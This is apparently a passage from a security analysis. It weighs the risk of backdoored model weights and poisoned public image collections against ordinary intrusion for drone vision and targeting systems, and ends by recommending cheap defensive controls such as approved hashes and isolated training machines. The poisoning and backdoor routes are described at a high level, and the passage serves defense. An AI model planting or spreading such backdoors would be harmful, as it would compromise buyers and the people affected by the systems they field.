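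The short removal times for malicious packages, from 8 minutes to half a day, don't indicate how long a backbone would stay on a hub if its publisher had trained a backdoor into the weights. A programmer who compares two versions of a package can find the added lines and read them. Comparing two versions of a weights file shows only millions of changed numbers, and a legitimate update looks much the same.

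### Which threat to deal with first

Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker with access to the computers will usually find ordinary intrusion more practical than adversarial machine-learning attacks. They add that such an intruder can achieve what a backdoor would, for instance by slowing the system down or flooding its operators with false alarms. The recorded incidents fit this position well. The one publicly known operation against a drone's vision software, the theft of a development kit described earlier, was also an ordinary break-in.

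Briglia and colleagues accept that poisoning a very large model is often impractical, because the attacker must control an expensive training process. But their structural backdoor needs only a small code change and a few example prompts. The expired domains behind public image collections are also cheap, which suggests that poisoning can cost little. The expense of training protects object detectors less than it protects large language models, since a university laboratory can train a detector on COCO.

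The low price covers only part of the work, because the attacker must also get the backdoored model to the right buyer, hope that the backdoor survives fine-tuning and compression, and then put a working trigger in front of the camera. Intrusion takes fewer steps and produces results sooner.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an attacker still has to get a backdoored model to the team that will use it. Briglia and colleagues themselves cite the LiteLLM compromise as proof that attackers can tamper with trusted AI software before it reaches users. Someone who could publish a malicious version of LiteLLM could have published a tampered backbone with similar access. Checking files against approved hashes would stop either one from reaching a team that had already vetted a clean version.

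A buyer with a limited budget should therefore start with approved hashes, fixed software versions, a waiting period and isolated training machines. These controls are cheap, would have stopped most of the known attacks, and block several ways to insert a backdoor. They don't protect against a dishonest publisher or poisoned public images. If the system chooses targets for weapons, the buyer should spend next on defending against those two threats, because the likely attacker is a state and the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of what a state would do.
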